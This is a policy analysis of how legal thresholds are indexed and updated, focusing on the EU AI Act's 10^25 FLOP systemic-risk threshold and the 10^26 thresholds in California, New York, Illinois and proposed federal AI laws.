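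The banks closest to the thresholds have the most to gain, as they did in 2018. The Reuters report names U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist as near the top threshold, and *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) lists American Express and the American business of Deutsche Bank among the biggest beneficiaries. Lawyers and analysts also expect more mergers, because mid-sized banks have avoided deals that would take them over a threshold.

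By early December the Fed was also preparing five-year indexation for the fixed dollar amounts in rules it alone controls, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Bowman told Congress that some of those amounts were four decades old. Congress would have to change the amounts set by statute, such as the 2018 law's $250 billion threshold. Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, describes a Republican attempt to index bank thresholds by statute.

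### Why legislators give up control

Legislators who index a number lose the chance to take credit for each increase. Congress raised Social Security pensions by vote, often in election years, until 1975, when they began to rise automatically with prices. In *Automatic Government*, the political scientist Kent Weaver studied such decisions in six areas, including pensions, tax brackets, the minimum wage and the pay of members of Congress. He argues that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, and that indexation spares them awkward votes.

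This suggests that legislators have more reason to index a threshold for companies when raising it themselves would not win votes or donations. A vote to raise the merger threshold can look like a favour to monopolists, while a refusal annoys businesses that have to file. Indexation spares legislators both complaints. The 2018 bank bill was different because Democratic senators facing difficult elections wanted to be seen helping small banks.

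Weaver's argument also implies that indexation is weakest when overriding it becomes popular. By law, members of Congress are due an automatic pay rise, but they have blocked it year after year since 2009 because voters dislike it. A company threshold attracts much less public attention, so its indexation formula is probably safer. Congress has not overridden the merger index in two decades, even during the two recent falls.

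### When an agency may not change the number

If a statute sets a number and provides no way to update it, an American agency must apply that number. The Clean Air Act requires permits for sites that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the site and the permit. Those numbers suit pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, but a large building's heating system can emit that much carbon dioxide. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to regulate greenhouse gases, it estimated that applications for one kind of permit would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. It therefore set a separate threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases.

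In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *UARG v EPA* that the EPA could not replace a number in the statute with its own, even though the EPA's number was far more sensible. The Court held that an agency has no power to revise "clear statutory terms that turn out not to work in practice", so only Congress could make the change.

The Court solved the practical problem by ruling that greenhouse gases alone would no longer trigger the permits, though sites that needed a permit anyway for other pollutants could still have to limit their greenhouse gases. Those sites produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, while the additional sites the EPA had wanted to cover produced only about 3%. A court can therefore substantially change what a threshold covers without changing the number, but only when somebody brings a case.

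Agencies have more freedom when Congress lets them set the number, but perhaps not enough to index it. Salaried managers and professionals in the United States have no right to overtime pay if they earn above a certain salary and do certain kinds of work. Congress let the Labor Department define this exemption. In 2024 the department raised the salary threshold from $35,568 to $43,888. It also scheduled an increase to $58,656 for January 2025 and automatic updates every three years after that.

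A federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule in November 2024, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Texas Federal Court Overturns DOL's 2024 Overtime Rule Nationwide* (2024) explains that the decision applied to every employer. The court objected that such a high salary test displaced the question of what work people did. According to the National Law Review, it separately rejected the automatic updates, holding that they violated the required rule-making procedure and that Congress hadn't clearly authorised them. Jackson Lewis notes that an appeals court had already confirmed the Labor Department's power to set a salary threshold. On this reasoning, an agency can set a number and later change it, but it can't commit in advance to a series of increases.

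The same objection could be raised against the FDIC's similar rule, but it rests on one trial court's ruling, and the FDIC did invite comments on its formula. The more important difference may be who would sue. Employers went to court over the higher overtime threshold, which costs them money, but an ordinary depositor would struggle to prove an injury from a higher threshold that relieves banks of duties. In the greenhouse gas case, an appeals court had dismissed the challenges to the EPA's higher threshold because the challengers could not show injury from a change that only relaxed the law. American courts are therefore more likely to stop an automatic update that adds duties than one that removes them.

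### What the EU allows legislators to delegate

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a delegated act can't change the essential elements of a law. A law that delegates a power must also define its aims, content, scope and duration, and the Parliament or the Council can later revoke it. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders, the Court of Justice held that a choice is essential if it requires legislators to weigh conflicting interests.

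A number that determines who must comply looks essential on that test. Legislators can still delegate an update if they have made the political choice themselves. In the Digital Services Act, they set the threshold at a tenth of the population and let the Commission only recalculate the resulting number. They were more cautious in the Digital Markets Act and gave the Commission no power to change the thresholds. Article 51(3) of the AI Act goes further than either, because it lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold as technology develops and gives it no formula for doing so.

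A wider power to change the number is more useful when no published measure tracks the risk, but it is easier to challenge in court and gives companies more to lobby for. California's AI law is more cautious, with officials recommending updates every year and the legislature deciding whether to adopt them.

### What lobbyists target instead

Indexation protects a threshold against drift in the one measure it follows, and it removes the regular votes at which companies could ask for a higher one. Companies can still ask for a different index, as they did when they asked the FDIC to use GDP. A new index can change a threshold's future values, and few people outside the industry would notice. Congress used this method on income tax brackets in 2017, when it moved them to a slower-growing measure of inflation. The switch changed no bracket immediately, but it raises taxes a little more each year.

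People who want to change an indexed threshold can also press for a different base year. Congress raised the merger threshold in 2000 but measured growth only from fiscal year 2003. If it had counted from 2000, the threshold would now be nearly $150 million. The starting number matters even more, because every later adjustment multiplies it. An industry that expects its threshold to be indexed therefore has good reason to focus on winning one large increase before indexation begins.

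Delegation protects against changes that no index would capture, such as cheaper technology or new evidence of harm. It also moves the decision from several hundred legislators to a few officials whom companies can meet regularly and supply with data. The Fed's last three heads of supervision wanted quite different rules for mid-sized banks, so the bank lobby's prospects changed with each appointment. Tight criteria and published reasons reduce this risk if someone can enforce them. Congress asked presidents for reasons before each increase in the computer export limit but accepted poor ones.

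Legislators can still amend the law under any of these arrangements. They changed the sustainability reporting thresholds less than three years after the Commission had adjusted them for inflation by delegated act.

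## The EU's 10^25 line for AI models with systemic risk

The AI Act gives the European Commission a wide power to update the compute threshold, worded as a duty. The Act entered into force in August 2024. By December 2026 the Commission hadn't changed the threshold, although governments and companies had been asking for a higher one for almost two years.

### How the presumption works

The threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Article 51 puts a model in a stricter class, "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". A recital to the Act, reproduced by the compliance company Holistic AI, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. That would be hard for a developer to judge alone, so under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have such capabilities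 if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large training run starts, so a notification can arrive months before there is a finished model to test.

Article 52 of the AI Act lets a developer contest the classification by arguing in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under its guidance, the European Commission accepts evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It generally doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, because a model that refuses dangerous requests still carries the risk that the refusals are meant to reduce. The developer has to comply with the rules for systemic-risk models while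 the Commission considers the case.

This right should become more useful as the leading models are trained with compute further above the threshold. In 2023, a model just above 10^25 FLOP was close to the best available. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was trained with about 46 times that much compute, so a developer whose model is just above the threshold can often argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models. But if dozens of developers can make the same argument, their cases are hardly exceptional, and the Commission has to examine each one.

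The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the number of users, the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. These duties apply even if the model is released under an open-source licence. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers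 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If a model above the threshold was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that a developer builds from the same large training run as one model, so the 2027 deadline may also apply to a version released in late 2026 under a new name.

### Where the number came from

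The Commission's original proposal of 2021 sorted AI systems by how people use them. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. That chapter was one of the most contested parts of the final negotiations. In late November 2023, France, Germany and Italy did not support a compromise from Spain, which then chaired the Council, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. They wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* reports that France and Germany worried regulation would disadvantage their own developers, and that the dispute threatened the whole Act.

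Negotiators settled the issue during a 22-hour session that began on 6 December, and Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the new class of models to proposals from the Commission and the Spanish presidency. The paper also finds elements of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in the agreement, which helps explain why the agreement combines a numeric threshold with designation and a right to rebut.

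Earlier drafts already set the threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the American reporting threshold at the time. According to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, Commission officials said the figure was meant to capture the leading models of the day, but that legislators hadn't discussed whether it would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. If both statements are right, the legislators probably accepted a technical estimate without debating which companies it would affect.

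The governments that opposed the rules objected more to binding duties than to the number itself. Philipp Hacker (2023), a German law professor and early critic of the number, approved of the duties but thought the threshold was too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Since then, almost all the pressure has been to raise it.

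Epoch AI's estimates show how far the threshold has moved relative to the largest models. It began at about half of GPT-4's compute, and the same share of Grok-3's would be

10^25 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25) ≈ 48%

0.48 × (4.6 × 10^26) ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Even raising the threshold to 10^26, the number most often requested, would leave it lower relative to Grok-3's training compute than the original threshold was relative to GPT-4's.

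### A duty without a date

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated acts "when necessary" to "reflect the state of the art". The recital describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Neither text sets a date or a formula for these changes.

They also leave it unclear when a change becomes necessary. If the class is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, the Commission should have raised the number by now. But the Commission's guidance also describes the threshold as an amount of compute that indicates a model could significantly affect the EU market through its reach or its potential harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. On that reading, the release of a larger model is no reason to exempt a smaller one, and better algorithms might justify a lower number.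 The Commission can find support for either reading, which makes it hard to prove that it has neglected its duty.

The European Commission's *Article 97* requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before adopting the act, and then to send it to the Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, but neither can rewrite it. Blocking it requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. An act adopted in mid-December 2026 could take effect in mid-March 2027, in mid-June after an extension, or before mid-March if both institutions said they wouldn't object.

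The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews itself unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this.

A fixed date would make the duty easier to enforce. Sweden sued the Commission for missing a deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that interfere with hormones, and in 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken EU law. A government that sued over Article 51(3) would first have to show that a change was "necessary".

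The 2026 amendment of the AI Act gave the Commission until August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product law. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission objected that a deadline could turn a continuing task into a "one-time exercise". This is a fair objection to a single deadline, but it doesn't apply to a review every year or two.

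### Requests for a higher threshold

*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a French government paper dated 20 January 2025. In it, France asked the Commission to revise the threshold and the other criteria by 2 August 2025, when the duties would start. The request was part of France's suggestions for simplifying EU law, although the Commission could have made the revision without a new law. France also called for a pause in legislation and for applying the Digital Markets Act to the whole AI industry, a change that would mostly burden large foreign companies.

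*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a mid-2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to speed up the delegated act and raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August. It argued that 10^25 covered less capable models than legislators had intended.

On 18 July 2025 the Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models, partly to answer companies' complaints about the burden (Reuters, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The guidelines set out how to count compute but left the threshold at 10^25.

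Less than two weeks later, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September. By then Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned about advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold, along with a rebuttal mechanism. Since Article 52 already allows rebuttal in exceptional cases, they presumably wanted something developers could use more routinely. Their support strengthened the case for an update because they had no obvious commercial reason to want one. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

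The requests continued after the September meeting. In October the German government sent Brussels a ten-page list of requested changes to digital law, and heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that it wanted criteria beyond computing power. France then asked in the Council to raise the threshold to 10^26 through the AI omnibus, without success. In February 2026 the main German industry federation, BDI (2026), complained that the Commission still hadn't adjusted it.

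Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

No delegated act has changed the threshold since then. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments in force on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. In November, Holistic AI's *Article 51*, which the company checked against the EU's official text, described the article as unchanged since its adoption. A delegated act still in its objection period wouldn't appear in either text, but the Commission doesn't seem to have published a draft of one.

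### Why the Commission might leave the number alone

The Commission had a good tactical reason to keep the threshold out of the omnibus. If it had asked legislators to amend Article 51, they could also have weakened the duties in the articles that follow, much as they raised the due diligence threshold that the Commission had left out of its sustainability proposal. A delegated act avoids this risk because the Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject it, but proposing one during the negotiations might still have encouraged governments to ask for more. This explanation has been weaker since the omnibus entered into force in July 2026.

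Keeping the threshold out of the omnibus also had a drawback. Legislators had to finish the omnibus before August 2026, but no deadline forced the Commission to decide on the threshold.

Those who want to change the rule also disagree about what should replace it. France wanted a higher number, Germany wanted criteria beyond compute, and BDI wanted a flexible test based on actual risk instead of "arbitrary numbers". Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, question whether training compute is a necessary criterion for estimating risk, because developers can now get strong results from small, specialised or distilled models. They want the AI Office to reconsider its use of compute. Their think tank, CERRE, received support from Amazon and Microsoft for the project but states that the companies bear no responsibility for the paper.

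Capability tests are the obvious alternative, but they are difficult to write into law. The industry submission of 2025 calls them the best measure in principle, yet warns that relying fully on benchmarks would create legal uncertainty. Models soon get nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, developers move to new ones, and nobody has standardised how to run them. The submission therefore supports compute "for now", with capability tests as an optional alternative. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models.

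Article 51(3) may also be too narrow to permit the more ambitious proposals. It lets the Commission amend the thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, so the Commission could probably add a capability test to the compute threshold. Abolishing that threshold would be riskier, because a court might decide that only legislators can do that.

Legal certainty is another reason for caution. A large training run can take months, so the threshold might change before a developer that planned around 10^25 FLOP finishes its run. Lowering the threshold could impose duties on a model deliberately kept small, and raising it would release companies that had already paid to comply. These problems justify announcing changes early and giving developers time to adapt, but they don't justify keeping the same number indefinitely. BDI's paper lists legal certainty among its priorities, yet a flexible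 test of "actual risk" would be much less predictable than a number.

The Commission also has few people for this work. The unit that enforces the rules on advanced models has 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 already had 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, which leaves about three officials for each. Developing a new test and defending it to 27 governments would take some of those officials away from supervision. But a small staff is also a reason to raise the threshold, since every additional developer means more notifications and rebuttals to examine. The lack of staff therefore explains a delay in changing the threshold better than it explains a preference for keeping it.

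A simpler reason may be that the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules before August 2026 and had promised to spend the first year helping developers comply. An outdated threshold therefore burdened companies less than the complaints suggest. The Commission can also concentrate its inspections on the most advanced models without changing the law, which would relieve smaller developers in practice but leave them legally exposed.

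Weaver's argument about blame fits this case quite well. An increase would look like a concession to the companies it exempted, and a reduction would anger France and Germany. The Commission has no index to attribute either change to, so whoever proposes a new number has to defend it.

### The 10^23 figure in guidance

The Commission was much quicker to change the lower threshold, for general-purpose models, which appears only in its guidelines. It chose 10^23 as the typical compute for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, the dataset would contain

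10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3. The smaller Llama 3 model, at about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, is above this threshold but far below 10^25. Developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, help the companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these.

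| | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| What it indicates | The model is general-purpose | The model has high-impact capabilities |
| Where it appears | Commission guidelines | Article 51(2) |
| Legal effect | Indicative | Binding presumption, open to rebuttal |
| How it can change | The Commission revises its guidelines | Delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block |
| Changes so far | Raised from 10^22 before final publication | None |

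The Commission says that 10^23 is "not an absolute rule". A model above it may lack the necessary range of abilities, for example if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below it may still qualify. The Commission can apply the number flexibly because a company can always argue from the definition in the Act, though this gives developers less certainty than a number in the law would.

A change to Article 51 would also affect companies that modify a model with systemic risk without knowing its original training compute. Their limit is a third of the Article 51 threshold, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would also raise their limit tenfold. Arguments for a higher threshold, however, have mostly concerned new models rather than modifications.

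## The 10^26 and $500 million lines in American AI law

France asked the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which is already the usual number in American AI law. President Biden introduced it in an executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then California legislators had begun using the number, and three states now have it in their statutes. Legislators usually combine it with a financial test, such as one based on revenue, and they have rewritten that test many times.

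### An interim figure

Biden's order required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety test results. It instructed the Commerce Department to define which models this covered and to keep the definition up to date. Until it did so, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The department hadn't adopted a permanent definition when the order ended.

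Commerce officials also used 10^26 in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework to determine which unpublished model weights needed an export licence. The Trump administration withdrew the framework without enforcing it.

State legislators kept the general threshold and dropped the biological one. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for 10^26, and the number's origin as a stopgap supports that view. But legislators could adopt the number without imposing duties on any existing product, because no model on the market had reached it in 2023.

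### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed the first state bill to use the number, SB 1047, in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, wanted to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A new state board could have updated the definition by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, summarises these provisions. (It gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", confusing a total with a speed.)

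The cost test had a useful side effect. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, so $100 million would have bought

10^26 × (100 ÷ 70) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The computation that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so by late 2026 $100 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations. A fixed cost test therefore acts as a slow form of indexation. It keeps exempting developers who reach 10^26 only because chips have become cheaper, but the amount of computation it exempts grows much more slowly than the largest training runs do.

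SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down completely before they started training it. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, and they couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeated violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

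A year later, Newsom signed a law with the same compute threshold and an even narrower scope. His argument about small models applies at least as well to that law. The biggest change was in the burden on developers, so the 2024 bill's duties were probably a bigger obstacle than its threshold.

### From $100 million to $500 million

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to none, and the Assembly committee approved it by ten to none. Despite these votes, Wiener had reason to satisfy the opponents of his last bill, because the governor had vetoed it.

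In early September 2025, Wiener narrowed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes, which it says were meant "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and dropped the independent audits due from 2030. The committee considered the new text six days after it was dated, and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

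The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill. Three other business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee doesn't record which of them asked for $500 million, but the last three argued in a joint letter against any test based on a developer's size. They said, as they had about SB 1047, that small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

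That argument has merit, but besides a broader law, the three groups also asked in their letter for lighter penalties, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents and at least 60 days to correct a violation. If Wiener had removed the revenue test, they could have cited the worries of thousands of smaller companies in their next round of requests.

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the bill was meant to implement, had given the same advice. Their worry about huge retailers matters less here, because a company that only experiments with AI won't train a model above 10^26. But a start-up can raise billions before it sells much, so it can afford a $70 million training run, or one several times that, while its revenue is still far below $500 million.

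Such a start-up has only light duties under SB 53. For each new model it must publish basic facts, such as the release date, the languages it supports and the intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and the law protects its employees if they report certain dangers. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

The bill's supporters included labour unions, AI safety groups and one large developer, Anthropic, which wrote that the bill rightly exempted smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. Anthropic also said the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did. A company that already meets the requirements has less reason to fight the law and some reason to defend it, since the law stops competitors from saving money by disclosing less.

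| Text | Compute | Test of money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Over $100 million to train the model | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, before September 2025 | 10^26 | Over $100 million in annual revenue | Amended |
| California SB 53, final | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the strictest duties | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 10^26 | Over $100 million spent on compute | Amended |
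| New York RAISE Act, from March 2026 | 10^26 | California's language | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | California's language | Law |

The revenue test also limits how many developers will face the heavier duties as compute gets cheaper. More developers will cross 10^26, but those with little revenue will only have to publish the short report and meet the other light duties. This may explain why American developers have put less pressure on the compute threshold than European developers have. The AI Act has no revenue test to spare small companies that cross 10^25.

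### A yearly recommendation

The final version of SB 53 has the California Department of Technology review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, instead of letting the Attorney General change the law's definitions. The department then sends recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change anything. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of the reports due under this section, showed none filed as of August 2026.

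The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier" of AI development, which suggests a number that rises with the largest training runs. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the review by noting that better training methods may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which would be a reason to lower the number. The department will have to choose between these aims or recommend something other than compute, which the committee's analysis also allows.

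Some of the factors the department must consider favour keeping compute. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria closely follow the ones Bommasani and colleagues used to compare thresholds. A compute threshold is simple, and a developer can apply it before training, unlike a test of dangerous capabilities. It does less well on verification, since outsiders often have to estimate the compute used.

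The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as long as this fits the state law's purposes. A federal change could therefore soon lead the department to recommend the same change in California.

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until 1 June 2026 and said it might publish them with the senders' names, which would at least show who wants which threshold. Companies can lobby over the review every year, but raising or lowering a threshold would still require a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. The law therefore protects the thresholds better from hasty amendment than from becoming outdated.

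### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still changing. *California's SB 53*, a comparison by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the act originally applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. The New York bill would have fully covered a start-up that had spent $300 million on compute and earned $100 million in revenue, while California's law would have left it with the light duties.

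The original New York bill was stricter in other ways. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. However, it had no procedure for reviewing its definitions.

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill with the legislature before signing it, and the legislature then passes them as "chapter amendments". According to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments removed the compute-spending test and the clause on distilled models and adopted California's language instead, and Illinois's law, SB 315, matches that language. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states' laws had been enacted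 by October 2026.

A uniform definition lets a developer work out once whether three laws apply to it, and lets regulators compare what developers report. But New York gave up both the clause that addressed the distillation loophole and the spending test that would have covered well-funded start-ups with few customers.

### The federal bills of summer 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft used the 10^26 threshold, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that its main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models.

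This last provision, known as preemption, drew most of the criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a national maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, also opposed preemption, though it liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk.

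Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft over seven weeks of consultation and narrowed its preemption, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. In July they introduced part of it as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Obernolte's office. He also praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork".

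The bill kept 10^26 but replaced the $500 million test. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tiers below it. The sums cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10^26 | Publish a report on each model; report critical incidents |
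| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; register; have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Have a licensed outside organisation assess safety continuously |

The spending test improves on a simple revenue threshold because it counts only what a company spends on developing AI. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, though it might not have to in California. A software company that had $3 billion in revenue over the same period and trained one model above 10^26 would stay in the lowest tier if it spent only $400 million on AI.

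Companies would also have a new number to dispute, their AI development spending. That total could depend heavily on whether it includes, for example, the cost of a data centre used partly for training and partly for answering customers' questions. A developer near $1 billion could avoid an audit if such costs were excluded.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and it was still there in September, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows.

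### A number that officials could only raise

Under the July bill, a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The official could not lower them, as a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, an automated summary of the bill, says the official would review the thresholds at least every two years and that changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

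The official's power to raise the thresholds but not lower them doesn't fit its purpose. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the official was supposed to set the thresholds so that they cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If training methods improve enough that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, covering its developer would require a lower threshold. But only Congress could adopt one, as with the numbers in the greenhouse gas case. Apparently the official couldn't reverse an excessive increase either.

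Allowing only increases might make companies less hostile to the bill, because an official couldn't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. Legislators may also prefer to decide themselves who takes on new duties. But each scheduled review could then only keep or raise the threshold, so companies could lobby every time without risking a lower one. Officials chose to raise the limit on computer exports at every revision, but they were also free to lower it, which the July bill would not allow.

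A higher compute threshold would also have narrowed the government's emergency powers. The bill let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it was a frontier model. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 to reduce paperwork for small developers, the Secretary could no longer suspend a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. Legislators could avoid this by giving the emergency power a separate threshold or no threshold at all.

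In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to other parts of the bill, including the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute it had in mind.

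### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked its 10^25 threshold. In the part of his post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

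Sacks was right that a fixed compute threshold would cover more companies as computation gets cheaper. If prices keep falling at the same rate, the chips for a run of 10^25 operations will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028, down from about $7 million in 2024, and many start-ups could pay that. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most technology companies use or adapt other companies' models rather than train large ones from scratch. A revenue or spending test would also exempt most of the start-ups that do train them.

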